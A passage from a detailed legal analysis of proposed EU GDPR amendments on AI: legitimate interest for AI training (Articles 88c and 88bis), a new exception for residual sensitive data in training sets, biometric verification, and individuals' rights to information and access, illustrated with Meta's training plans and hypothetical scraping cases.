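### Meta's training plans

In May 2024 Meta began telling European users that it would train AI models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, with legitimate interest as its legal basis. noyb, a privacy group in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in eleven countries. Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is its lead regulator. Meta paused the plan in June at the regulator's request. The regulator then asked the EDPB for a common position, and the Board answered in Opinion 28/2024.

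The European Data Protection Board accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interest, both to train a model and to run it. It gave a chatbot that assists users and a system that detects fraud as examples of acceptable interests. On necessity, it told regulators to ask whether the developer could build the model with less personal data, or with none. For balancing the developer's interest against people's rights, it listed circumstances that affect what people can expect, including whether the data were public, what relationship the person has with the company, the site's privacy settings, and whether the person knows that the data are online.

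A developer whose interests would otherwise be outweighed in the balancing test can try to change the result by adding safeguards. It could mask names, leave out sites that object to scraping, or wait between collecting the data and training on them so that people have time to object. The Board counts only measures that go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Keeping the dataset secure, for instance, does not count because Article 32 already requires it.

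A developer's mistakes can also affect the buyers of its model. If the developer trained the model without a valid legal basis and the model still contains personal data, a bank that deploys it must check for itself how the developer obtained the data. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation. The industry wants a clear rule in good part because one defect at the training stage could reduce the value of every product that uses the model.

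In April 2025, Meta returned with a revised plan to use adults' public posts and comments, along with people's conversations with its AI assistant, but not private messages between friends or the accounts of minors. On 21 May, the Irish authority announced that Meta had acted on its recommendations by making its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use, extending the notice period and filtering the data. The authority asked Meta to report by October on how well these measures worked.

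The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI products as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, through which it tries to influence a product's design before launch. Meta therefore had the regulator's comments, but the announcement was not a decision that its training was lawful. The regulator took a tougher approach to X in August 2024, when it went to the Irish High Court over the company's use of Europeans' posts to train its Grok model. X agreed to suspend the practice.

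The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, sought an injunction to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to begin. The judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not have reached its goal equally well by less intrusive means, given how much data a model needs. When they weighed that interest against those of users, they counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public and open to search engines, that Meta removed direct identifiers, and that users had been notified and could object or make their posts private.

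The judgment is useful to developers, but it is one regional court's view after the brief examination that urgent proceedings allow. It also rests on Meta's particular safeguards, so it would give little support to a company that gave no notice or wanted to use private messages.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) now apply the same three steps to companies that scrape other people's websites. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains that consent is hardly an option, because posting in public does not mean agreeing to scraping. According to REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, even a general-purpose model with no fixed use can serve a legitimate interest, but indiscriminate crawling weakens the case for necessity. The regulators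 therefore already treat legitimate interest as the usual basis for this kind of training, without any new article.

### Article 88c clause by clause

Under the European Commission's text, a controller may rely on legitimate interest, "where appropriate", for processing that it needs in the context of "the development and operation" of an AI system or model.

The word "operation" makes the article much broader than the debate about training suggests. The AI Act defines an AI system as, roughly, a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That covers a chatbot, but also a bank's fraud detector, a shop's product suggestions and a program that ranks job applicants. The Act has no general definition of an "AI model". The phrase "in the context of" broadens the article further, since a company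 might claim that it keeps its customer records in the context of operating an AI system even when AI is a minor part of the service. The requirement that processing be necessary should rule out the worst of these claims.

The proposed article mentions only the controller's interests, so in this respect it is narrower than the current Article 6(1)(f), which also covers the interests of third parties. A publisher that opened its archive to help a university train a model would be acting in the university's interest and would have to rely on Article 6(1)(f) directly.

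The article makes an exception where another EU or national law explicitly requires consent, as the ePrivacy Directive and the Digital Markets Act do. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data across certain services without consent, though the Cologne judges saw no forbidden combination in Meta's plan.

The mention of national law in Article 88c is more surprising, because the Court held in *ASNEF*, a 2011 case from Spain, that member states may not add their own conditions to the legitimate-interest basis. Governments could argue that Article 88c lifts that restriction for AI. A developer might then need consent in one country but not in its neighbour, which would conflict with the proposal's aim of simplification.

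The proposal keeps the balancing test in nearly the same words as the current GDPR. The controller can't rely on its interest where the interests or rights of the data subject override it, "in particular where the data subject is a child". But the Commission joined this exception to the one about consent with the word "and". Read literally, a developer would lose its legal basis only if another law required consent and the balance also went against it. Recital 30 rules out that reading, because the developer would still have to meet all the other conditions of Article 6(1)(f), but it would be safer to correct the article.

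The phrase about children is also in the current law. It gives their interests extra weight but doesn't ban the use of their data. A platform usually knows its users' declared ages and can leave minors out, as Meta did. A company that scrapes the web doesn't know who wrote a post, and neither kind of company can easily tell when an adult's public photos show a young child. A careful scraping company would avoid whole sites, such as school pages and homework forums.

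The article's other paragraph lists safeguards. Developers would have to keep personal data to a minimum when they choose sources, train and test. They would also have to be more open with people than usual and let anyone object unconditionally. The list also covers personal data that remain in the finished model. It says developers must "protect against non-disclosure" of such data, but the drafters must have meant "protect against disclosure".

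The list begins with "such as", which leaves it unclear whether every item is compulsory. If the items are only examples, a developer could argue that some other measure was an adequate substitute for the unconditional right to object. The Board now counts an unconditional opt-out in the developer's favour in the balancing test, as a measure beyond what the law requires. If the list made that opt-out compulsory, a developer in a close case might have to offer something more.

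### The Council's Article 88bis and Parliament's draft

EU governments at first rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that their second compromise explicitly opposed the article, and the later compromise that Truth on the Market criticised in June also omitted it. The April headline was misleading, because deleting Article 88c would still have left developers with Article 6(1)(f), on which they already rely.

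The article came back under Ireland's presidency of the Council, which began in July. In September ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teaching unions, protested against a leaked draft that recognised legitimate interest for both controllers and those who deploy AI. The resulting text is Article 88bis of the Council mandate. noyb's *AI* (2026) and Cornelißen disagree sharply about what the article would do, but give compatible accounts of its contents.

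| | GDPR today | Commission's Article 88c | Council's Article 88bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Article 6(1)(f) requires it | The article repeats it | It follows from the link to Article 6(1)(f), on Cornelißen's reading |
| Safeguards | General duties, including Article 24 | A list written for AI | A reference to Article 24 |
| Right to object | Article 21, with exceptions for the controller | Unconditional | A reference to Article 21 |

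noyb argues that the Council's references add nothing, because Articles 21 and 24 apply anyway. For processing based on legitimate interest, that is correct. But according to Cornelißen, the Council would apply the safeguards and the right to object to AI processing on any legal basis. At present Article 21 generally gives people no right to object to processing that a contract with them requires, so the Council text might help, say, a customer whose insurer runs an AI system as part of her policy. This is a small gain beside the unconditional right in the Commission proposal. The Council also wants the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized firms, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

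Parliament has not yet taken a position on Article 88c. According to MLex's summary, the GDPR part of Parliament's draft report concentrates on individual rights and automated decisions. If Parliament deleted the article, negotiators in the trilogue would have to settle whether the GDPR needs an article on AI at all. If it kept the Commission's safeguards, they would agree on the legal basis and argue about developers' obligations to individuals.

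### Does the article confirm the law or tip the balance?

noyb calls the Council text a "digital expropriation". On its reading, companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they train or use AI. They could take whatever they hold, including chats and posts from decades ago, and data about people who were never their customers. Schrems had made a similar case a month earlier in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

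If noyb were right, the burden of proof would shift. Today a company under investigation has to show that it weighed the interests correctly. If AI interests prevailed by default, the regulator or the user would have to show that the case was an exception, and the user would have to do so without seeing the training data.

Cornelißen, by contrast, reads the same text as preserving the balancing test, because that test is part of Article 6(1)(f). This seems the better reading. An article that refers developers to Article 6(1)(f) brings in the whole provision, including the exception for cases where the data subject's interests prevail. The evidence is stronger still for the Commission's version, which repeats that exception and adds "where appropriate". The recitals also support this reading. Recital 30 states that AI developers "may" pursue a legitimate interest, whereas recital 32 states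 without qualification that scientific research does, so the drafters evidently could have written a firmer rule for AI development if they had wanted one.

An automatic result would also be open to challenge in court. In *ASNEF* and *Breyer*, the Court ruled that national law cannot fix the outcome of the balancing for whole categories of data without allowing a different result in a particular case. Those rulings protected controllers from strict national laws, so they are an imperfect precedent. But the Court drew on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also binds the EU's legislators.

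Law firms have described the Commission's article in noticeably different terms. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* expects it to "confirm" that developers can rely on legitimate interest. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and GDPR* reads it as stating that processing for AI "will constitute" a legitimate interest. Even on Taylor Wessing's reading, the developer merely has an interest worth weighing. noyb's argument needs that interest to win as well, and nothing in the Commission's wording provides for that. (noyb is also unreliable on the politics. It names Germany as a supporter of the Council text, but Germany voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.)

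Still, the fear has some basis, because EU judges try to give every provision some practical effect. Since Article 6(1)(f) already covered AI, a judge might conclude that the legislators added Article 88bis to give AI interests more weight than others. EDRi (2026) accepts legitimate interest for AI when companies apply the three-step test correctly, but it also worries about how people could read the new article.

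In their joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS did not strictly oppose the article, but they doubted that it is needed. They found that it would not clarify the matter, since companies would still have to go through the three steps. If the legislators keep the article, the regulators want it to be clearer about the assessment, the right to object and transparency, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

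Industry sees a benefit in having the rule in the GDPR itself. The European AI Forum (EAIF, 2026) reads Article 88c as clarifying that developers may use this legal basis. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the article among the proposal's gains, with some reservations, because it removes uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe. Osborne Clarke also expects more certainty, but no fundamental change of policy.

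They are partly right. The Board's opinions don't bind judges, and the Court of Justice could rule that training on personal data at this scale can't rest on legitimate interest at all, much as it did for Meta's advertising in 2023. An article in the GDPR would make such a ruling very unlikely. It would help individual developers much less, because their lawyers would still have to weigh each source of data and could get it wrong. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* calls the legal basis shaky even after the Council's agreement. A company that wants to know whether it may scrape a particular forum would learn more from the draft scraping guidelines than from either version of the article.

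Latvia objected on other grounds. In comments that the Council of the EU collected in March 2026, it argued that Articles 88a to 88c raise concerns about the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever tools a company uses. Suppose two lenders score loan applicants from the same records, one with a machine-learning model and the other with a points table its staff wrote. Only the lender with the model would come under Article 88c. If the article makes it easier to rely on legitimate interest for AI, that lender gains an advantage from choosing the method that is harder to explain. If the article only confirms existing law and adds safeguards, the same lender has extra duties. A supporter could justify the safeguards by pointing to problems that large models cause and a points table doesn't, such as memorised personal data, but this doesn't explain why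 AI needs its own clause on the legal basis.

In *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (2016), Lokke Moerel, a professor of technology law at Tilburg University, and Corien Prins argued that the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation no longer suits data that companies constantly reuse. They wanted a legitimate-interest test to govern every stage from collection to deletion. By that standard, Article 88c goes only part of the way, because it puts legitimate interest at the centre for AI alone and leaves purpose limitation as it was. But their argument relied on companies actually weighing the interests at each stage, so it does not support a presumption in the developer's favour.

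### Public posts and private messages

Suppose a woman in Nantes has answered questions about fruit trees on an open gardening forum since 2012, under her own name. In 2026 the company in Lyon copies the forum to train its language model. The company's interest is legitimate. It needs the language and knowledge in her answers but hardly needs her name, so it should mask the name if it can reliably do so. It should also be able to explain why it chose this forum instead of copying everything it could access.

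According to SKW Schwarz, the draft scraping guidelines give particular weight in the balancing test to people's control over their data, the chilling effect of feeling watched, and reasonable expectations, which depend for example on whether the website technically excludes scraping. Her posts are public, the forum allows crawlers, and advice on pruning reveals little about her. She could not have foreseen a language model in 2012, but the company collected her posts in 2026, and recital 47 refers to expectations at the time of collection. By then, people who left text on an open website had at least some reason to expect its use in a language model. This reasoning is generous to scrapers, and a regulator might well answer that nobody should have to go back through fourteen years of posts whenever the technology changes.

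A lot then depends on what the company does to protect her. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* mentions a public list of scraped sources, as complete as possible, and a way to opt out before collection begins. Early notice matters because, as Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) points out, the Board acknowledges that a model can't easily unlearn what it has learned. With an early opt-out, masked names and tests for memorised text, the company should pass. Without them it would be a close call, and if the forum had blocked crawlers or catered to teenagers, the company should fail. Article 88c would not change these results, though it would give her a stronger right to object. Article 88bis probably wouldn't change them either.

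A social network might still hold messages that two friends exchanged between 2011 and 2014, while one of them was going through a divorce. If the network wants to use them to train an assistant that drafts replies, the draft scraping guidelines do not help, because they exclude data that a company already holds.

The network's interest is as legitimate as the Lyon company's, but it is already doubtful that the processing is necessary. The network could ask its users for volunteers, as the tennis association could have asked its members, or pay people to write sample conversations. It would reply that volunteers are too few or too unlike its other users, and it might be able to prove that for some smaller languages.

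The balance is much less favourable to the network. The two friends wrote the messages for each other, and neither had any reason to expect this use when the network collected them. The messages describe a marriage, money and perhaps a child, and say a good deal about a spouse who may never have used the network. Masking names helps less than it does on the gardening forum, because people who know the couple could recognise them from the story. If Facebook's users could not reasonably expect personalised advertising, it is hard to see how these two could have expected their messages to be used to train an AI model. Meta left private messages out of its AI training plan.

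The network would also have to show, under the purpose limitation principle, that training an assistant is compatible with delivering messages. Neither version of Article 88c would remove that requirement. The ePrivacy Directive generally requires users' consent before anyone else stores or monitors their communications. The network would argue that this protection ends once a message has arrived, but that is contested. Where such a law explicitly requires consent, the network could not rely on Article 88c instead.

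If the article confirms existing law, the network loses the balancing test under either text, as it should under current law. If noyb is right about the Council text, the network wins the test without having to argue its case, and the friends would have to rely on purpose limitation and whatever protection the ePrivacy rules give to a message sent fifteen years ago.

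## Sensitive data left in training sets

Legitimate interest would probably let the company in Lyon train on the gardening forum. But a man on the forum might mention that he now prunes the pear trees alone because his wife has Parkinson's disease. His remark is health data about his wife, and Article 9 of the GDPR bans the company from processing it unless one of the article's ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of them, so the company couldn't lawfully use the remark even if it needed the text, masked every name and offered an opt-out.

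Most of the exceptions suit organisations that know whose data they hold, such as employers, hospitals and churches. The company cannot rely on explicit consent here because it does not know who the wife is. Nor can it rely on the exception for data that people have made public themselves, because it was her husband who told the forum. Anyone who copies the open web will collect many remarks like this. Article 9 is therefore a harder obstacle to web-scale training than Article 6, under which a developer can at least argue that its interest should prevail.

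The Commission proposes a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for developing and operating AI. A new Article 9(5) sets its conditions.

### How far the ban reaches

The Court of Justice held in August 2022, in case C-184/20, that the ban covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly as well as explicit statements. This makes the ban harder to obey. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests. The country's ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The declarations did not mention sexual orientation, but a reader could often work it out from the partner's name. The Court held that publishing the names therefore counted as processing sensitive data.

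By the same reasoning, a wedding notice for two men is sensitive data, and a question about where to buy halal meat in Rennes arguably is too. In *Lindenapotheke*, a German case from 2024, the Court treated the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online as health data, even though some customers may be buying for somebody else. A filter that searches for disease names will miss most data of this kind.

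The Court's 2023 judgment on Facebook's advertising, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, held that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company wanted it. If a company gathers sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and can't separate them when it collects them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. Read literally, the judgment could make it unlawful to copy the entire forum because of the remark about Parkinson's disease.

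Developers can cite *GC and Others* (2019) in their favour. In that case, the Court of Justice applied the ban on processing sensitive data to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google doesn't have to check every page in advance, but it must examine a link when someone asks for its removal. The Cologne judges who refused to stop Meta's AI training in 2025 used similar reasoning. They held that the ban would protect third parties mentioned in users' posts only once those people asked Meta to remove their data.

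That analogy is generous, because a search engine links to a page that someone else has published, while a developer makes its own copy and trains on it. The Court has since been stricter in *Russmedia*, a December 2025 judgment about a Romanian classified advertising site, which required the operator to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. A developer that relies on the Cologne reasoning today takes a considerable risk, and this is the best argument for a rule in the GDPR itself.

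### The procedure in Article 9(5)

The new exception would cover only sensitive data that the developer does not want, and Article 9(5) prescribes how to handle such data. Recital 33 of the European Commission proposal excludes cases where the developer needs the data for its purpose. For example, a company building a tumour detector needs health data, so it would still have to rely on an older exception. The AI Act has a separate rule for deliberately using sensitive data to detect bias.

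The company in Lyon would first have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data. It could keep its crawler away from patient forums, dating sites and the pages of churches and trade unions, then filter what it had copied. Under recital 33, it must take such measures "in an effective manner" and continue them for as long as it develops and runs the system.

Some sensitive data will get through anyway. If the company finds such data in its training, testing or validation sets, or in the model, it must remove them. In a stored dataset, an engineer can delete the husband's post or just the words about his wife.

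If removing sensitive data from a finished model would take disproportionate effort, the company may leave the data in place, but it must prevent the model from using them to produce outputs and must not disclose them or make them available to third parties. Recital 33 gives the example of memorised data that the company could remove only by re-engineering the model. Removal from large models will often require this, so the fallback would probably be the normal rule after training.

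This fallback is demanding because a filter has to recognise the wife's diagnosis to stop a chatbot from revealing it. The company could keep a list of facts to block, but that list would itself be a file of sensitive data. It could also block whole topics or names, which is crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake, but until the error was fixed, the chatbot couldn't mention anyone called David Mayer.

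If a company knows that its model has memorised diagnoses, publishing the model's parameters would seem to make those diagnoses available to third parties, which Article 9(5) would forbid. The Commission's article has no special rule for openly published models. A developer that wanted to publish would have a strong reason to clean its data before training, but also a reason not to test the finished model too thoroughly.

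The Commission's wording could let a developer avoid removing sensitive data by not looking for them. The duty to remove such data begins when the developer "identifies" them, and the article doesn't expressly require a search. A company that ran one filter at the start and never looked again would have identified nothing more to delete. A regulator could argue that the company's measures were not effective, but would have to prove this about a dataset that only the company had examined.

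### What a filter leaves behind

In a hypothetical example, the company copies 100 million pages, 1% of which contain health data about somebody. Its filter catches 95% of those pages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million pages with health data | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| 99 million other pages | 1,980,000 | 97,020,000 |

The filter is quite good, but it leaves 50,000 sensitive pages, about one in every 1,900 that the company keeps. It also removes 1.98 million harmless pages. These make up roughly two thirds of all removals because harmless pages outnumber sensitive ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate affects many of them.

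The company could make the filter stricter. If it caught 99% of the sensitive pages but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would leave in 10,000 sensitive pages and remove 9.9 million harmless ones. Employees could check the pages that the first filter kept, but at ten seconds a page this would take about 270,000 hours, a year's work for about 170 people. Large language models also train on far more than 100 million pages. With ten billion pages and the same rates, the first filter would miss five million sensitive ones.

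Filters remove harmless pages on some subjects more than others. A health filter would tend to flag medical textbooks, hospital websites and advice from patients' groups, so the chatbot would be worse at answering medical questions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence of this from another kind of filter. It examined a well-known training set whose makers had dropped every page containing a word on a list of mostly sexual and offensive terms. The list removed about 42% of the documents in African American English and 6% of those in White American English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were among the most likely to be removed, though many were harmless. A filter for data on sexual orientation could easily do the same, and would then remove pages about the people whom Article 9 protects.

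No realistic filter can remove all sensitive data from a web-scale dataset, even if information that a reader could only infer is not counted. If the law allowed none of this data to remain, developers could comply only by not using web data.

### The Council's narrower wording

The Commission's article would cover any processing of sensitive data "in the context of" developing and operating AI, if the developer followed the procedure. The word "residually" appears only in the recital. According to a Council of the EU note, the Council's Presidency proposed early in the negotiations to limit the exception to incidental and residual processing. The governments' negotiators addressed this in the Council's compromise text of 21 May 2026.

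| | Commission proposal | Council compromise, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Processing in the context of developing and operating AI | Only "incidental and residual" processing in that context |
| Sensitive data that the developer finds | It must remove them | It must erase them |
| When it may leave them in place | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Erasure is impossible or takes "manifestly disproportionate" effort |
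| Data left in place | No use in outputs, no disclosure to third parties | The same, and no further processing for other purposes |
| What users type into the system | No rule | Outside the exception, according to the recital |
| Checks | Measures throughout the system's life, according to the recital | Regular checks that the measures work, with full documentation |

The requirement for regular checks largely closes the gap for developers that would rather not look for sensitive data. A company that had to test its filter periodically and record the results would eventually find the 50,000 pages.

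The governments continued negotiating until October but kept the main limits. According to Cornelißen, the Council mandate allows sensitive data in training data only if their presence is incidental and residual, and developers may not collect them on purpose. Developers must delete any they find or, where that isn't technically possible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. If the final wording excuses developers from deletion only when it is technically impossible, it would be stricter than the May compromise, which also excused them when deletion would take manifestly disproportionate effort.

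Parliament's view is less clear. MLex's summary of Parliament's draft report doesn't mention Article 9. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political camps in Parliament were still far apart on the Digital Omnibus in early October. If Parliament voted to delete the exception, developers would have to rely on the Cologne reasoning and hope that the Court of Justice agrees with it. If Parliament accepted an exception for stray data, it would mainly have to negotiate with the Council over how strict the conditions should be.

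### Residue, effort and use

Neither the Commission nor the May compromise gives a figure for "residual". The 50,000 pages in the example seem residual as a share of what the company keeps (0.05%), but not if they describe the health of 50,000 people. A percentage test would favour the largest developers, because the more pages a developer copied, the more sensitive pages it could keep.

"Incidental" is a better test in some cases. A company that copies a forum for people with depression knows it will collect sensitive data, so it can hardly call that data incidental. A general crawl is harder to judge. Recital 33 in the May text describes a controller that "did not initially envisage" processing sensitive data. Every developer knows that the web is full of such data, so on a strict reading nobody who scrapes it could use the exception. The drafters presumably meant that the developer didn't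 seek the data, and it would be safer for them to write that.

The case law on inferences makes the problem worse. If the wedding notice and the question about halal meat both count, sensitive data make up a substantial part of a web crawl rather than a small remainder. Courts would then have to interpret "residual" broadly enough to cover data that no filter could be expected to find, or define sensitive data more narrowly for training sets than for an official's online declaration. Neither text includes guidance on this choice.

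The developer would be the first to judge whether removal takes disproportionate effort, and it wouldn't need permission to leave the data in its model. A regulator might review the decision years later, and a court after that. Under the May text, they would at least have the developer's written assessment.

They would also need to know what the effort should be proportionate to. Spending several million euros to retrain a model is disproportionate if the training data contains a single remark about someone's Parkinson's disease, but perhaps not if anyone can extract 50,000 diagnoses with the right prompt. If the developer's budget also matters, a start-up could keep data that a large company would have to remove.

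Deleting a page before training takes almost no effort, but removing its traces afterwards may mean retraining the model from scratch. A company that filtered carelessly could therefore make removal difficult and then use that difficulty to justify keeping the data. The requirement to take effective measures first gives some protection against this, because a careless company would lose the exception altogether. But strict enforcement would mean declaring a finished model illegal, and regulators might hesitate to do that over a filter that was merely mediocre.

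The word "operation" raises a separate problem. If a user asks the chatbot whether her new heart medicine is safe with grapefruit, the company could argue that, under the Commission's text, it processes her question in the context of operating an AI system and so can rely on the exception. Her question is very different from stray remarks in a web crawl, and the duties in Article 9(5) to find and remove data make little sense for a question the chatbot has to read to answer.

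The Council's recital excludes sensitive data that a company collects through prompts. The company would need another exception, most likely the user's explicit consent. The exclusion should still apply if the company later trains a model on the user's conversation, because it depends on how the company obtained the data. This limit is sensible, but in the May text it appears only in a recital. A user who asks about her brother's epilepsy can't consent for him, so the company would have no good exception to rely on for his data under the Council's text, just as it has none today.

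A chatbot that searches the web while it answers is harder to classify. If it opens the gardening forum to find out when to prune a pear tree, it incidentally processes the remark about Parkinson's disease during operation, and nobody typed that remark into a prompt. The exception would probably apply under both texts. The system would then have to keep the diagnosis out of its answer, which is easier than removing memorised text from a model.

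### Objections to the exception

In their joint opinion, the regulators welcomed the aim of an exception for incidental and residual processing but asked the legislators to clarify its scope and ensure safeguards throughout the system's life, according to the EDPB. The May compromise addresses both requests, at least in its wording, so the governments are much closer to the regulators on this exception than the Commission is on the definition of personal data.

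In its March 2026 comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia also objected that this exception is not technologically neutral, and warned that it could fragment the law. A digital library that copies the gardening forum for its archive acquires the same remark about the same woman, but if it has no AI system, it can't use Article 9(2)(k), however careful it is. The Commission justifies the exception in recital 33 by saying that AI development can involve very large amounts of data and that the law should take account of how well a developer can identify and remove sensitive items. Both reasons apply equally to the library. Latvia's objection has merit, though a neutral exception for all stray sensitive data would weaken Article 9 much more.

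Article 88bis doesn't lift Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data, so noyb's warning that AI companies could use almost everything they hold is wrong for that kind of data. A social network that trained on twenty years of private messages could not plausibly call the details about people's health, sex lives and religion incidental, because it would know that private messages contain many such details.

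A better criticism would be that outsiders can't check the developer's judgments. The developer decides what is incidental, evaluates its own filter and assesses how much effort removal would take, all in documents that the people concerned will never see. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes a statement by Helen McEntee, the Irish foreign minister, defending the mandate as "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights". Whether she is right about Article 9 will depend heavily on how often regulators ask for those documents and test the models themselves.

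### Biometric checks under the person's own control

The Commission also proposes Article 9(2)(l), an exception for biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans. It has little to do with training AI and has attracted far less opposition.

Recital 34 distinguishes two uses of biometrics. Identification systems compare one face with many in a database to find out who someone is. Verification systems compare a person's face or fingerprint with a single stored record to confirm that she is who she claims to be. Article 9 currently bans both uses unless an exception applies. A business often has to ask for explicit consent, which is a weak basis at work because employees can't easily refuse.

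The new exception would cover only verification, and only if the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, are under the person's sole control. For example, a laboratory that wants its staff to open a storeroom by fingerprint could give each employee a card that holds a digital record of their fingerprint, and the reader at the door would compare the finger with the card. The laboratory could not use the exception if it kept the fingerprints in an ordinary central database, but the Commission would allow it to store them centrally in encrypted form if each employee alone held the key to their own record.

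The EDPB made a similar distinction in Opinion 11/2024, on face recognition at airports. It found that a system could comply with the GDPR if passengers kept their face data on their own devices, or if the airport stored the data and only the passenger held the key. It rejected designs in which the airport or the airline held the keys. In their joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS welcomed the new exception.

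The Council's May compromise would tighten the rule on biometric checks. A person would have sole control only if she can decide when and how the system uses her data and the business has no technical means of reading the data in decrypted form. The Commission's recital would allow the business to learn the data for a very limited time during the check. Under the May text, businesses should also prefer methods without biometrics where possible, so the laboratory would have to explain why a card and a PIN weren't enough. Negotiators were still adjusting the recital in a draft mandate of 22 June.

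Neither version would let the fingerprint reader's manufacturer collect the staff's fingerprints to improve its software. Training the software is not necessary to confirm a person's identity, and if the system works as the exception requires, the manufacturer never has the fingerprints in a form it could read.

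## What individuals could still demand: information, access, objection and human review

A company that relies on legitimate interest, or on the new exception for sensitive data, makes most of its judgments in private. The people concerned can check those judgments by using their rights to be informed, to get a copy of their data, to object, and to have a human review an automated decision.

Suppose the baker in Lille, whom a chatbot wrongly declared bankrupt, applies online for a personal loan of €12,000. The bank buys a credit score from an agency, combines it with her account history and refuses her within a minute, without any employee seeing the file. The bank also keeps her application to train the next version of its software. She may need all four rights: information, access, objection and human review. The woman in Nantes, whose gardening posts were used to train a language model,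 needs the first three.

Parliament's draft report largely keeps the safeguards for these rights from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex. The clearest disagreements so far are therefore between the Commission and the governments.

### Information

Under Article 13, a company that collects data directly from a person must tell her who it is, why it wants the data, on what legal basis, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights she has. If software alone will make a significant decision about her, the notice must also meaningfully explain the logic. At present the company may leave out only what she already knows.

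The Commission would widen that exception. A business could skip the notice if it had a clear and limited relationship with the person, its activity was not "data-intensive", and it had reasonable grounds to assume that she knew who it was and why it used her data. The recital's examples are a craftsman and a sports club. The exception would not apply if the business passed the data to others, sent the data outside the EU, made automated decisions or created a high risk for the person. The bank lets software decide, so it would still have to give the baker a notice.

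The plumber who installs her heating might not benefit either. The GDPR's definition of "recipient" includes processors, so if he keeps his customer list in an online accounting program, he arguably passes the data to a recipient and loses the exception. On that reading, the exception would mainly help businesses that keep their records on paper or on their own computers.

The exception matters more for AI when a business wants to use data it already holds for a new purpose. Article 13(3) currently requires a further notice before the new use begins, and the Commission's exception would cover that notice too. A sports club that trained a small model on its own membership records to predict who was about to leave might not have to tell its members, as long as the processing was low-risk and the data stayed in the club.

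Governments saw this problem early. According to EDRi, their February draft excluded businesses that intended to use the data for other purposes, and required that the person actually have the information. They had loosened the second condition by June, when the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a Presidency note dated 11 June, again referred to reasonable grounds to assume that the person has it. But the June exception covered only the initial notice under paragraphs 1 and 2, so the club would still have to announce the new use. EDRi would prefer to leave Article 13 unchanged. If it is changed, EDRi wants businesses to have to prove that they meet the conditions.

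This has little effect on scraping, because a company that copies a forum does not collect the posts directly from the people who wrote them. Article 14 covers that situation, and the Commission would leave it unchanged. The company must normally inform people within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In that case, it must protect their interests in other ways, for example by publishing the information. In practice, this means that the woman in Nantes is informed only through a page on the website of a company she has never heard of.

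A Polish case gives some idea of how much it matters to notify people. The data company Bisnode had copied the details of several million traders from public registers. It emailed notices to the roughly 90,000 whose email addresses it had, and more than 12,000 of them, or about 13%, objected. For the others it put a notice on its website, arguing that letters would cost too much. In 2019 Poland's regulator fined Bisnode about €220,000, holding that a company with people's postal addresses could write to them. A Warsaw court later agreed for traders still in business, but made the regulator reconsider the fine.

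Traders who discover they are listed in a commercial database may object more readily than people whose old forum posts helped to train a chatbot. A company that receives few objections after publishing a general notice can't infer that people agree, because most of them probably never saw the notice.

The public list of scraped sources in the EDPB's draft guidelines would help a little, since the woman in Nantes could check it for her forum. But she has to ask the company whether it holds her own posts.

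### Access

Under Article 15, anyone can ask a company whether it has data about them and get a copy, the first one free. The company must also disclose why it uses the data, who receives it and, if it got the data elsewhere, any available information about the source. If it makes automated decisions, it must explain the logic behind them. The baker can use this right to get her score and check whether her file contains somebody else's debts or a false bankruptcy.

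A company that has scraped the web may reply that it can't tell which records belong to the person asking. Article 11 allows that answer, but the person can then supply their username and links to their posts, and an engineer can search the stored dataset for those. Engineers have no comparable way to search a trained model. The developer can prompt the model for information about the person, but output that contains none doesn't prove that the model retains nothing about them.

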